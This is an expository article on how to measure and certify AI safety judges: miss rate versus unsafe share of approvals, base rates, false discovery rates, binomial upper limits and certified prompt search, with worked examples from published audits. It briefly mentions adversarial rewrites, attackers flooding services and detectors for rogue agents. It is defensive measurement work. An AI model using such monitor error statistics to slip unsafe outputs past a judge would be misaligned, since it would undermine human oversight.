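# Bounding the share of unsafe outputs among those an AI judge approves

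## What can an approving judge get wrong, and how is each error counted?

An AI judge is a language model or a classifier that scores another model's output and approves or rejects it. Companies place judges between a model and its users because no staff could read everything a deployed model writes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form, in which a general-purpose model receives a system prompt that states a safety policy, reads a text, and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. Other judges return a score, which the operator turns into a decision by choosing a threshold. Some systems also let humans review the outputs that are not approved, but nobody rereads the approved ones. In *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024), for example, a statistical procedure selects the outputs that a user may trust, and human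 experts can evaluate the rest.

The thing under judgement here is the output, which can be safe when the request was not. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, a Chinese-language benchmark for safety judges, keep the two apart: a harmful request that meets a clean refusal counts as safe, while an ambiguous or educational-looking request may still draw an unsafe answer. (Jawad and colleagues label user queries instead, as malicious or benign. The arithmetic is the same.)

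A judge that only approves or rejects can err by approving an unsafe output or by rejecting a safe one. Jawad and colleagues treat the first error as worse, because a missed attack exposes the system while a wrongly blocked request mostly reduces usability. They therefore cap the rate of missed attacks and let through as much harmless traffic as the cap allows. How much protection the cap gives depends on how that rate is defined.

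### Ten mistakes and three denominators

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs and 2% of them are unsafe. This 2% is the base rate, π, which is the unsafe fraction of all the outputs the judge evaluates. Suppose also that the judge approves 5% of the unsafe outputs and 90% of the safe ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Safe | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
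| Total | 8,830 | 1,170 | 10,000 |

The dangerous mistakes are the ten unsafe outputs the judge approved. The table has three possible denominators for turning this count into a rate.

Dividing the 10 unsafe approvals by the 200 unsafe outputs gives the miss rate, β = P(approved | unsafe), which is 5%. Dividing by the 8,830 approvals gives the unsafe share of approvals, φ = P(unsafe | approved), which is about 0.11%. Dividing by all 10,000 outputs gives the unsafe approvals per output judged, P(unsafe and approved) = πβ, which is 0.1%. The miss rate is about 44 times the unsafe share, and this ratio grows as unsafe outputs become rarer. The unsafe share and the unsafe approvals per output judged are close only because this judge approves most outputs. If it approved 10% of the safe outputs instead of 90%, there would be 990 approvals, and the unsafe share would rise to about 1% while the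 unsafe approvals per output judged stayed at 0.1%.

Different people need different fractions. A red team, whose job is to get something harmful past the judge, needs the miss rate, because it is the chance that the judge approves a given unsafe output. A developer comparing two judges also needs the miss rate, since it does not depend on how many unsafe outputs were in the test set. Someone who acts on approved outputs needs the unsafe share. In one application from Gui and colleagues, a model drafts radiology reports from X-ray scans, and only selected drafts go to doctors. A doctor who receives one needs to know how often such drafts are wrong, and the fraction of bad drafts that the filter caught does not tell her that. An operator who answers for total harm needs the unsafe approvals per output judged, because multiplying that by volume gives the number of unsafe outputs released. At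 a million outputs a day, the judge in the example releases a thousand unsafe ones.

The safe row shows how often the judge wrongly rejects safe outputs. The safe pass rate, s = P(approved | safe), is 90%, so the judge rejects 980 safe outputs. If all 1,170 rejected outputs go to human reviewers, those reviewers will read about five safe outputs for every unsafe one.

### The same error under several names

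Published work rarely uses the plain names above, and the technical names depend on which verdict the writer treats as "positive". People who evaluate safety judges usually let positive mean unsafe, just as a positive medical test means disease. Approving an unsafe output is then a false negative. The miss rate becomes the false negative rate, and the unsafe share becomes the false omission rate, the fraction of negative verdicts that are wrong. Jawad and colleagues use this convention. Yang and colleagues also use it when they compare seven automated judges by their recall on unsafe responses (1 − β) and their false positive rate on safe ones (1 − s). Calculating the unsafe share from those two figures also requires the base rate.

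A statistician who wants to certify approvals labels the errors the opposite way. For each output, Gui and colleagues set up a null hypothesis, the claim that stands until evidence overturns it. Their null hypothesis is that the output is not "aligned", meaning that it fails whatever criterion the user has chosen. If the criterion is safety, the null hypothesis is that the output is unsafe. When there is enough evidence of safety, the procedure rejects the null hypothesis, which means approving the output. This use of "reject" is easy to confuse with rejecting an output when reading the two literatures together. The ten unsafe approvals are now false positives, or false discoveries.

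The number of unsafe approvals per output judged corresponds to the per comparison error rate in hypothesis testing. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, define this rate as the expected number of wrongly rejected hypotheses divided by the number tested.

| Quantity | In the example | If "positive" means unsafe | If a "discovery" is an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
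| Miss rate, β | 10/200 | false negative rate | false positive rate, type I error rate |
| Unsafe share of approvals, φ | 10/8,830 | false omission rate | false discovery rate |
| Safe pass rate, s | 8,820/9,800 | specificity | power |
| Safe outputs rejected, 1 − s | 980/9,800 | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Unsafe approvals per output judged, πβ | 10/10,000 | no common name | per comparison error rate |

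People use "false positive rate" for two opposite mistakes. A vendor who advertises a judge with a 5% false positive rate may mean that it blocks 5% of safe answers or that it approves 5% of unsafe ones.

Careful writers have had trouble with these terms too. David Colquhoun, a critic of significance testing, used "false discovery rate" for the chance that a single "significant" experiment reflects no real effect. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) conceded that this might have been a mistake, because the literature on multiple comparisons uses the term in a different context. He suggested that "false-positive rate" might have been better, but that term usually means the chance of a significant result when there is no real effect. He had settled on "false positive risk" by the time of *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*.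 The distinction matters because an experimenter who observes p = 0.047 may think of a 5% chance of error, but under assumptions that Colquhoun considers reasonable, there is no real effect in at least 26% of such cases.

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* notes that the type I error rate gives the expected proportion of false positive results only when every null hypothesis is true. For a judge, this means that every output is unsafe. If the type I error rate were 5%, unsafe approvals would then make up 5% of all outputs, yet 100% of approvals would be unsafe.

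### One batch and the average over batches

The entry "false discovery rate" in the table needs a refinement, because statisticians define it for a batch of decisions. Benjamini and Hochberg consider a set of hypotheses of which a procedure rejects R. Among these rejections, V are errors. They study the ratio V/R, set it to zero when R is zero, and define the false discovery rate (FDR) as its expected value. The word "discovery" comes from a 1989 paper by Sorić, who used it for a rejected hypothesis. For the ratio itself Lehmann and Romano, in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, use the name false discovery proportion (FDP), and *Multiple testing* (2026) has it in one line:

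FDP = V / max(R, 1), and FDR = E[FDP].

In the example V is 10 and R is 8,830, so the FDP is about 0.11%. This figure applies only to that batch, and the next 10,000 outputs from the same source might include six unsafe approvals, or fourteen. The FDR is the mean FDP over all the batches that might have arisen, and the FDP of any one batch can be well above it. To compute the FDP, the operator would need the true label of every approved output, and having those labels would make the judge unnecessary.

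Setting the ratio to zero when the judge approves nothing makes it possible to control the FDR. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging only over cases with at least one rejection, but found that no procedure could keep that average down, because when every null hypothesis is true, a single rejection makes the ratio 1. Similarly, if every output in a batch is unsafe, the FDP is 1 whenever the judge approves anything. With the zero convention, a procedure can still meet an FDR target of 5% on such batches, provided that it approves nothing at least 95% of the time.

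The convention also makes the FDR slightly lower than the unsafe share φ. For a fixed approval rule and independent outputs, the FDR equals φ multiplied by the probability that the batch contains at least one approval. In a batch of 10,000, that probability is practically 1, so the FDR and φ agree. In a batch of one, it is 0.883, and the FDR drops to 0.1%, which equals the number of unsafe approvals per output judged.

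A stricter alternative to controlling the proportion of errors is to control the familywise error rate, which is the probability of even one false rejection (here, an unsafe approval). With ten unsafe approvals expected in 10,000 outputs, that probability is very close to 1, so the judge would have to be far less lenient to meet this criterion. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that in many problems an error matters less the more rejections accompany it. In screening chemicals for new drugs, for example, a few false leads among many good ones add little burden to the next round of testing. The argument also applies to draft reports or routine customer answers, but it applies poorly to an output that gives working instructions for a weapon, which does the same damage whether the judge approves ten harmless answers with it or ten thousand. For harms of that sort, the number of unsafe approvals matters,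 and a low proportion is reassuring only to the extent that the volume is small.

### Where the numbers come from

The operator does not know π, β and s in advance, so she has to learn about them from a calibration set, which consists of outputs with trusted safety labels that she reserves for setting or certifying the approval rule. Gui and colleagues randomly split their labelled data, then train a predictor of output quality on one part and calibrate on the other. Jawad and colleagues split theirs into three parts, for writing candidate prompts, certifying them and running a final test. The separation matters because a judge tuned on particular examples will usually do better on those than on fresh ones.

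Labels on past outputs are informative about new outputs only if the two sets are suitably alike. The usual condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the data does not change their joint distribution. The guarantee of Gui and colleagues requires each new output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs, given the other new ones. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, although those are not independent. If an operator labels 1,000 randomly chosen outputs from last week's log and applies the resulting rule to the rest of that log, the random choice ensures exchangeability. If she applies the rule to next week's outputs, she has to assume that they are exchangeable with the labeled ones.

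The assumption can fail by a wide margin. Yang and colleagues gave four models 538 base queries and 8,877 adversarial rewrites of those queries. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the base queries were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of responses to the rewrites. Calibration labels from the first set would be a poor guide to the second, even though the models and the safety policy were the same.

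Estimating the miss rate requires somewhat weaker assumptions. Jawad and colleagues assume only that their malicious calibration examples are drawn independently from the malicious inputs seen in deployment, and their benign examples from the benign inputs, in any proportion. The mix of malicious and benign examples can therefore differ from that of real traffic without invalidating an estimate of β, although the same difference would invalidate a direct estimate of φ.

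### Three misses in a published table

A published comparison shows how easily the denominators can be swapped. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful spoken requests. They used a language model to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and checked that judge against human annotators on 500 responses. They stratified the sample across five audio models, with and without the defence, and included responses to two kinds of adversarial attack on one of the models. The annotators did not know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on, or what the judge had decided.

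| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

Lin and colleagues write that the "false negative rate is only 3/500", but 3/500, or 0.6%, is the number of unsafe approvals divided by all outputs judged. The standard false negative rate divides by the number of unsafe outputs, which gives 3/186, or 1.6%, about 2.7 times as large. A user relying on the judge's "safe" verdicts would need the share of approved outputs that are unsafe, which is 3/274, or 1.1%.

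The slip does little harm to the paper's argument that the judge overstates the success of attacks. The judge did so on this sample, labeling 226 responses unsafe where humans labeled 186. In all 43 false alarms, the response clearly refused the request and then added related but harmless material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. Anyone who wanted to reuse the judge as a release filter would need to be more careful, because 3/274 and 3/500 both depend on the share of unsafe responses in the sample, which was 37% because of how the researchers assembled it. There is much reason to expect only 3/186, the share of unsafe responses that the judge missed, to hold elsewhere, and it is based on just three errors.

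The judge and the humans agreed on 90.8% of the responses, so overall agreement would not have revealed any of this. In a similar audit in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a DeepSeek-based judge agreed with the classifier Llama Guard on 90.25% of 400 responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Taking Llama Guard's labels as the reference, the paper reports a false negative rate of 26/62, which uses the proper denominator.

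| Audit | Agreement | Miss rate, β | Unsafe share of approvals, φ | Unsafe approvals per output judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 90.8% | 3/186 = 1.6% | 3/274 = 1.1% | 3/500 = 0.6% |
| *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* | 90.25% | 26/62 = 41.9% | 26/351 = 7.4% | 26/400 = 6.5% |

The 42% is measured against the labels of Llama Guard, another automated classifier, so it does not establish that the DeepSeek-based judge failed. The researchers' manual inspection of related cases suggests that this judge has a higher threshold for labeling a response unsafe. But if Llama Guard's labels were right, a judge with 90% agreement would be approving about two in five unsafe responses, even though more than 92% of the responses it approved were safe.

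## How does the base rate drive the miss rate and the unsafe share apart?

The judge in the worked example had a miss rate of 5%, but the unsafe share of its approvals was only 0.11%. The two differ so much because unsafe outputs were rare to begin with. Some algebra separates the effect of this low base rate from the effect of the judge.

Unsafe approvals make up πβ of all outputs judged, and safe approvals make up (1 − π)s. Every approval belongs to one group or the other, so the unsafe share of approvals is

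φ = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)s).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an approval. With π = 2%, β = 5% and s = 90%, it gives 0.001/0.883, or 0.11%, as before.

The formula becomes simpler in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. A base rate of 2% corresponds to odds of 1 to 49. Dividing unsafe approvals by safe approvals, instead of by all approvals, removes the sum from the denominator:

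φ/(1 − φ) = π/(1 − π) × β/s.

The first factor on the right is the odds that an output is unsafe before the judge evaluates it. The judge affects the result only through the second factor, β/s. In the example, β/s is 5/90, or 1/18, so an approval divides any starting odds by 18. Here it lowers them from 1:49 to 1:882.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, proves the same relation for verifiers in general. It inverts the ratio because it tracks the odds of a correct answer. Under this relation, a single approval can never improve the odds by more than the judge's ratio, however good or bad the model that wrote the output. If two judges in a row make independent mistakes given the true label, their factors multiply, so two judges like the one above would improve the odds 324-fold. If the second judge is a copy of the first, it approves whatever the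 first approved, so its factor is 1.

### One judge at five base rates

The table keeps the judge fixed at β = 5% and s = 90% and changes only the traffic.

| Base rate, π | Unsafe share of approvals, φ | β divided by φ | Unsafe share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 89 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 8 | 51% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 90% | 33% | 0.15 | 99% |

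The miss rate is 5% in every row, while the unsafe share varies by a factor of about 6,000. As long as unsafe outputs are rare, φ is close to πβ/s, and a tenfold rise in the base rate brings a tenfold rise in φ. (The last column belongs to the discussion of rejections below.)

Error rates of this size are realistic. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares 18 guard models and singles out PolyGuard-8B as well balanced on prompts. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones.

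The third column passes through 1 just below a base rate of 50%. Setting φ equal to β in the odds formula gives the crossing point:

π/(1 − π) = s/(1 − β).

For the judge in the table, the miss rate and the unsafe share are equal when the odds of an unsafe output are 0.90/0.95, which is a base rate of about 49%. For PolyGuard-8B, they are equal at a base rate of almost exactly 50%. The crossing is in the same region for any reasonably good judge, because s and 1 − β are both fairly close to 1. If both lie between 80% and 100%, the crossing lies between 44% and 56%.

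People who build test sets often balance them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee misconduct by AI agents, pairs every unethical sequence of actions with an ethical one for the same task. On a balanced set, the miss rate and the unsafe share are nearly equal, so a researcher who confuses them will publish nearly the right number and have no reason to notice the mistake. The two were also close in the audit by Lin and colleagues, where 37% of responses were unsafe. With the same judge on traffic where 1% of responses are unsafe, the miss rate would be 1.6% and the unsafe share would be 0.02%.

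### Two opposite misreadings

Suppose a poor judge approves 80% of unsafe outputs and 99% of safe ones, and the base rate is 0.1%. Out of a million outputs, 1,000 are unsafe, and the judge approves 800 of them along with 989,010 safe ones. The unsafe share of approvals is 0.08%. The operator can truthfully report that 99.92% of approved outputs are safe, but without any judge, 99.90% of the outputs let through would have been safe, so the unsafe share means little unless it is compared with the base rate.

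Something close to this could happen with existing systems. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models as checkers of bibliographic references, where the dangerous mistake is to approve a reference that another model hallucinated. Without lookup tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the valid references but caught only 47.6% of the hallucinated ones. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 found hallucinated references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. If 1.1% of individual references were also hallucinated, about 0.6% of the references Gemini approved would be hallucinated, and an editor who saw only that figure would not suspect that Gemini missed more than half of the hallucinated references. The real rate per reference must be lower than 1.1%, because each paper cites many works and not all the references in an affected paper need be hallucinated.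 At a lower rate, hallucinated references would make up an even smaller share of those Gemini approved.

Conversely, a low miss rate does not mean that nearly all approved outputs are safe. Suppose an attacker floods a service with harmful requests and 90% of the resulting outputs are unsafe. Of 10,000 outputs, 9,000 are unsafe, and the judge with a 5% miss rate approves 450 of them. It also approves 900 of the 1,000 safe outputs, so one in three approved outputs is unsafe even though the judge meets its specification.

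High base rates do not require an attacker. They also arise when a judge sits behind another filter. In the first worked example the judge rejected 1,170 outputs, of which 190 were unsafe, so a second judge that gives rejected outputs another chance faces a base rate of 16% where the first faced 2%. If it has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, it will approve about 9.5 unsafe outputs and 882 safe ones. Its unsafe share is then 1.1%, ten times that of the first judge. At the lowest and highest rates of unsafe responses that Yang and colleagues measured, 0.93% and 30.05%, the judge in the table would have unsafe shares of 0.05% and 2.3%. (The base rate can also drift after calibration, which is a problem for a later section.)

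### When an approval carries no information

If β equals s, the judge's factor is 1 and φ equals π. For example, a judge that approves 5% of outputs at random has a miss rate of 5%, the same as the useful judge in the table, but the outputs it approves are unsafe as often as unfiltered ones. Aksu shows that adding more judges of this kind does not help. If β exceeds s, approved outputs are unsafe more often than unfiltered ones, and the operator would do better to swap the two verdicts.

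The miss rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a judge is useful. *StepShield* (2026), a study of detectors for AI agents that have gone rogue, tested a pattern-based detector called StaticGuard, which caught 86% of the rogue behaviour but also flagged 78% of the harmless behaviour. It approved the other 14% of rogue behaviour and 22% of harmless behaviour, so its approval multiplies the odds that behaviour is rogue by a factor of 0.64. At the test set's base rate of 8.1%, approval lowers the chance of rogue behaviour only to 5.3%. The study's language-model judge missed 4.6% of the rogue behaviour and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless behaviour, so by the same arithmetic about 0.4% of what it approves would be rogue.

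Some popular summary scores also don't reveal when a judge is uninformative. The F1 score combines recall (1 − β) with precision, the fraction of a judge's flags that are correct. On a balanced set, a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of one half, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The smallest general-purpose model in *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score it would get by flagging every case. Flagging everything scores higher when most of the test cases should be flagged. In *Baszta*, a report on a Polish safety classifier, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) calculated that a program that labels every input as crime scores 0.910 on a test split where 322 of the 333 prompts concern crime. The main competing classifier, with its thresholds tuned for the task, scored 0.903.

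At the other extreme, approving everything makes β and s both equal to 1. φ then equals the base rate π, so approving everything meets any target above π. This problem comes up again in the discussion of rare harms.

### What is known about real base rates

Everything so far depends on π, but there is little evidence about π in deployed systems. Nobody can label all the traffic, and each published figure depends on a definition of "unsafe" and usually on an automated detector.

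In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass or fail proportions as their main or only measure. Such a proportion measures how a model responds to harmful requests, but not how often people make them. They therefore multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The estimates below for Claude 3 Haiku use refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark.

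| Category | Refused on the benchmark | Share of WildChat queries | Estimated harmful answers per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15% |

(These are the figures in the paper's appendix. Its main text swaps the values for violence and sexual content, and the products there do not match their factors.)

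The last column estimates the base rate in each category for a judge placed after the model. Refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the estimated base rates differ tenfold. With β = 5% and s = 90%, the unsafe share of approvals would be about 0.065% for sexual content and 0.0004% for hate. The choice of policy matters as much as the choice of model. If the categories do not overlap, the four together give a base rate of about 1.3%, and permitting sexual content would lower it to 0.13%.

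Yu and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration, with good reason. WildChat is not a random sample of AI use, the calculation assumes that a model fails on ordinary users' harmful requests as often as on benchmark prompts, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The differences between categories span three orders of magnitude, so errors of this kind should matter less for them than for any single figure.

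A more direct approach is to run a detector over what chatbots have written. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five services had shared through public links. OpenAI's moderation tool marked 3.2% of the chatbots' turns as toxic, with rates ranging from 1.8% on Perplexity to 6.3% on Grok. Detoxify, a different classifier, marked 1.6%. The two also disagreed on which service was worst. Claude had the highest rate under Detoxify, at 6.4%, but only 3.1% under OpenAI's tool, though the Claude sample was small. The paper also cites rates from OpenAI's tool for two older collections, 5.18% for WildChat and 4.12% for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

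When harm is rare, false alarms can make up much of what a detector reports. The fraction it flags is π(1 − β) + (1 − π)(1 − s), which does not fall to zero when π does. If a detector catches every toxic turn but also flags 2% of the clean ones, it flags about 3.2% of turns when 1.2% are toxic. Published prevalence figures based only on detectors may therefore be too high, or too low if the detector misses much of the harm.

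The base rate is higher in narrower settings and under broader definitions of harm. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports inappropriate replies in 10% to 16% of companionship conversations, depending on the model, based on about 100 constructed conversations per model. In a field study for *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested real-time warnings for chatbot users, an auditing model flagged 1,371 of 3,171 responses (43%) in the first week. The flagged responses were not confirmed to be harmful, but an operator who used the same criteria would have a base rate near the middle of the table above, where the miss rate and the unsafe share are almost equal.

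How much context a judge sees can matter just as much. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations from users in four countries of the Global South. It rated each response first in isolation and then against what the model could have known about the person. If we treat the first rating as the judge's verdict and the second as the truth, about 25% of the conversations the judge approved were unsafe for the person asking. Fitness advice was among the safest-looking kinds in isolation, but among the riskiest once the ratings took users' medical conditions into account.

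### Why rarity flatters approvals and spoils rejections

The odds formula has a twin for rejected outputs:

odds that a rejected output is unsafe = π/(1 − π) × (1 − β)/(1 − s).

For the judge in the table, the factor is 0.95/0.10, so a rejection multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by 9.5. Even so, at a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred rejected outputs are unsafe. When harm is rare, safe outputs make up most of both groups, which keeps the unsafe share of approvals low but also means that most rejections are mistakes.

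The unsafe shares of approvals and rejections also respond to different improvements in the judge. Suppose the judge passes 99% of safe outputs instead of 90%, with the same miss rate. At a base rate of 1%, the unsafe share of rejections rises from 9% to 49%, while that of approvals falls only from 0.056% to 0.051%. Halving the miss rate instead roughly halves the unsafe share of approvals and leaves that of rejections almost unchanged. Precision, which is the unsafe share of rejections, is therefore a good guide to the workload of human reviewers but not to the safety of what users receive.

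The effect can be large in reference checking. On a test split where 54% of the entries are hallucinated, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the valid ones, so about 87% of its flags were correct. If 1.1% of the entries were hallucinated, the same error rates would make only 6% of its flags correct, but 99.9% of its approvals would be correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that false alarms, not missed hallucinations, limit the use of such tools, because a person has to check every flag. This constraint applies to venues that screen submissions, but a reader who relies on an approved reference is concerned about missed hallucinations.

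The clearest data from real traffic come from Poland. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several safety classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models, and had annotators check every prompt that any classifier flagged. Górski and colleagues later ran three of the same systems on two test sets enriched with harmful prompts, PolyGuard-PL (43.7% harmful) and Gadzi Język (100% harmful). The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

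| Classifier | Correct flags, real traffic | False alarms, real traffic | Precision, real traffic | F1, PolyGuard-PL | Harmful prompts caught, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 66 | 19 | 77.7% | 0.475 | 67.5% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 65 | 141 | 31.6% | 0.816 | 99.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 66 | 515 | 11.4% | 0.766 | 98.5% |

On real traffic the three made almost the same number of correct flags, about 2.2% of all prompts, so false alarms account for practically the whole difference in precision. The classifier with the best precision there came last on both enriched sets. (The false positive rates that Wróbel and colleagues report, such as 0.63% for Bielik Guard, turn out to be false alarms divided by all 3,000 prompts, where the usual definition divides by the safe ones. With so few unsafe prompts it makes little difference.)

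Górski and colleagues explain the reversal by the difference in prevalence and by the different quantities on each side, and they warn that the ranking does not carry over from one kind of traffic to the other. The warning is sound, but prevalence cannot be the whole explanation. At any given base rate, precision ranks judges by (1 − β)/(1 − s), so changing the base rate alone cannot reverse that ranking. On PolyGuard-PL, Bielik Guard wrongly flagged 19.7% of the harmless prompts and HerBERT-PL-Guard 7.0%. If both had kept their PolyGuard-PL error rates on traffic with 2.2% harmful prompts, their precision would have been about 4% and 19%, respectively, but Wróbel and colleagues measured 78% and 32%.

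Other things must have changed along with the base rate. The harmless prompts in a test set may resemble harmful ones more closely than everyday prompts do. Górski and colleagues also refitted Bielik Guard's thresholds, whereas Wróbel and colleagues used the default ones and scored each classifier against its own definition of harm. These differences mattered a great deal here, but anyone who puts a benchmark's β and s into the formula with a realistic π assumes that they do not matter.

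Raising a judge's precision can also raise the unsafe share of what it approves. Version 1.1 of the smaller Bielik Guard corrected an oversensitive threshold for crime in version 1.0. Precision on real prompts rose from 67% to 78%, but recall on Gadzi Język fell from 70% to 56%, so the miss rate there rose from 30% to 44%. If misses on real traffic grew in the same proportion, the unsafe share of approvals grew by about half. Nobody knows whether it did, because the annotators read only prompts that at least one classifier had flagged.

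That choice saved a lot of labour, and it is tempting for any operator when harms are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to read, on average, about 1,800 of the outputs approved by the judge in the first table to find one that is unsafe.

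## Can a bound on the miss rate be turned into a bound on the unsafe share?

Testing a judge on outputs already known to be unsafe is a quicker way to find its mistakes than reading its approvals. Red teams and public benchmarks can supply these outputs. The number the judge approves gives an upper bound on the miss rate β, but a bound on the unsafe share φ also requires the base rate.

### An upper limit from a count

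Suppose an operator collects m unsafe outputs, drawn independently from the unsafe outputs the judge will face, and the judge approves k of them. The fraction k/m estimates β, but the true value may be higher. If she settled the approval rule before looking at these outputs, k follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability β. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit, named after two statisticians who published it in 1934, is the largest miss rate at which a count of k or fewer would still have probability at least δ:

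β_U = max{b : P(Bin(m, b) ≤ k) ≥ δ} = Beta⁻¹(1 − δ; k + 1, m − k).

Here Beta⁻¹(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. If k = m, β_U is 1. For any judge and any kind of output, the true miss rate exceeds β_U with probability at most δ over the draw of the m outputs.

The judge in the first worked example approved 10 of 200 unsafe outputs. With δ = 5%, the upper limit on its miss rate is 8.3%, so this sample doesn't certify a miss rate of 5% even though the observed rate is 5%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a shortcut for planning: the limit is at or below a target α exactly when P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ. By this test, the operator can certify 5% only if the judge approves at most 4 of the 200.

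When the judge approves none of the m outputs, the limit simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/m). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to tests of language models on harmful prompts, where zero harmful answers to 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57%.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

Most classifiers minimise the overall error rate. For a judge, this rate is πβ + (1 − π)(1 − s), which gives misses little weight when unsafe outputs are rare (small π). Neyman–Pearson classification instead caps the error rate on one class and minimises it on the other. For a judge, this means finding the rule with the highest safe pass rate s among those whose miss rate β is at most α.

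The obvious way to apply the cap is to pick the threshold at which the judge approves 5% of the labelled unsafe outputs. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, and the true error exceeded 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation did no better. Their "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any classifier that returns a score, sets aside n unsafe examples that played no part in training and sorts them by score, with higher meaning safer. It then approves only new outputs that score above the example of rank r, where r is the lowest rank that satisfies

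P(Bin(n, α) ≤ n − r) ≤ δ.

This is the same binomial tail as before, because n − r of the reserved unsafe examples score above the threshold. The strictest threshold available is the score of the safest-looking unsafe example, and even that one suffices only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. With α and δ both at 5%, the algorithm needs at least 59 unsafe examples. With α = 10% and δ = 5% it needs 29. (The paper gives 45 for that case, which is the figure for α = 5% and δ = 10%.)

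A cap on the miss rate also holds when the proportions of the two classes change. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) classifies posts about strikes on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, where censors delete an unknown fraction of the posts that report real strikes. Deletion gives those posts less weight in the overall error, so ordinary classifiers missed between 67% and 100% of them. Versions of the same classifiers with a 20% cap missed between 15% and 20%. Xia and colleagues prove that random deletion within a class leaves the best capped classifier unchanged. The drawback is that we can't infer how common the unsafe class is from a certified miss rate.

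### Certifying a judge that has only a prompt

The umbrella algorithm requires a score, but many hosted language models return only a verdict, without the probabilities behind it. Jawad and colleagues therefore adjust the judge's system prompt. For a judge with prompt p, their risk R(p) is the miss rate (β) and their utility U(p) is the benign pass rate (s). They offer two procedures for finding a prompt with high utility and a risk of at most α.

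The simpler procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), has four steps:

1. Run an automatic prompt optimiser on 20 random resamples of the training data, which gives 20 candidate prompts.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the risk of each candidate from separate certification data, with a failure probability of δ/20 each.
3. Keep the candidates whose limit is at most α.
4. Return the one that allows the most benign certification examples, or nothing if no candidate is left.

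Dividing δ by 20 is the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of the 20 limits fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, which is at most δ. All 20 therefore hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the operator may pick any of the certified prompts.

CPS can only return prompts that the optimiser wrote. CRISP, the second procedure, uses the certification results to write new ones. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites up to two prompts. The model revises the certified prompt with the best utility on the training data to allow benign cases that the prompt wrongly blocks. It also revises the uncertified prompt with the lowest training risk to catch attacks that the prompt misses.

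Ordinarily this would void the guarantee, because later prompts would adapt to the certification data. CRISP uses a method called Guess-and-Check to limit the information the search gets from those data. It first computes the upper limit from the training data, and if that exceeds α, the prompt fails without any use of the certification data. Otherwise it compares this limit with the one from the certification data. If the training limit is higher, the search receives that limit, which reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, the search receives a coarsely rounded figure, which uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out. Each check has finitely many possible results, so the training data and the search's random choices alone determine the tree of prompts it might write. The proof assigns each branch a failure probability, and these add up to at most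 δ.

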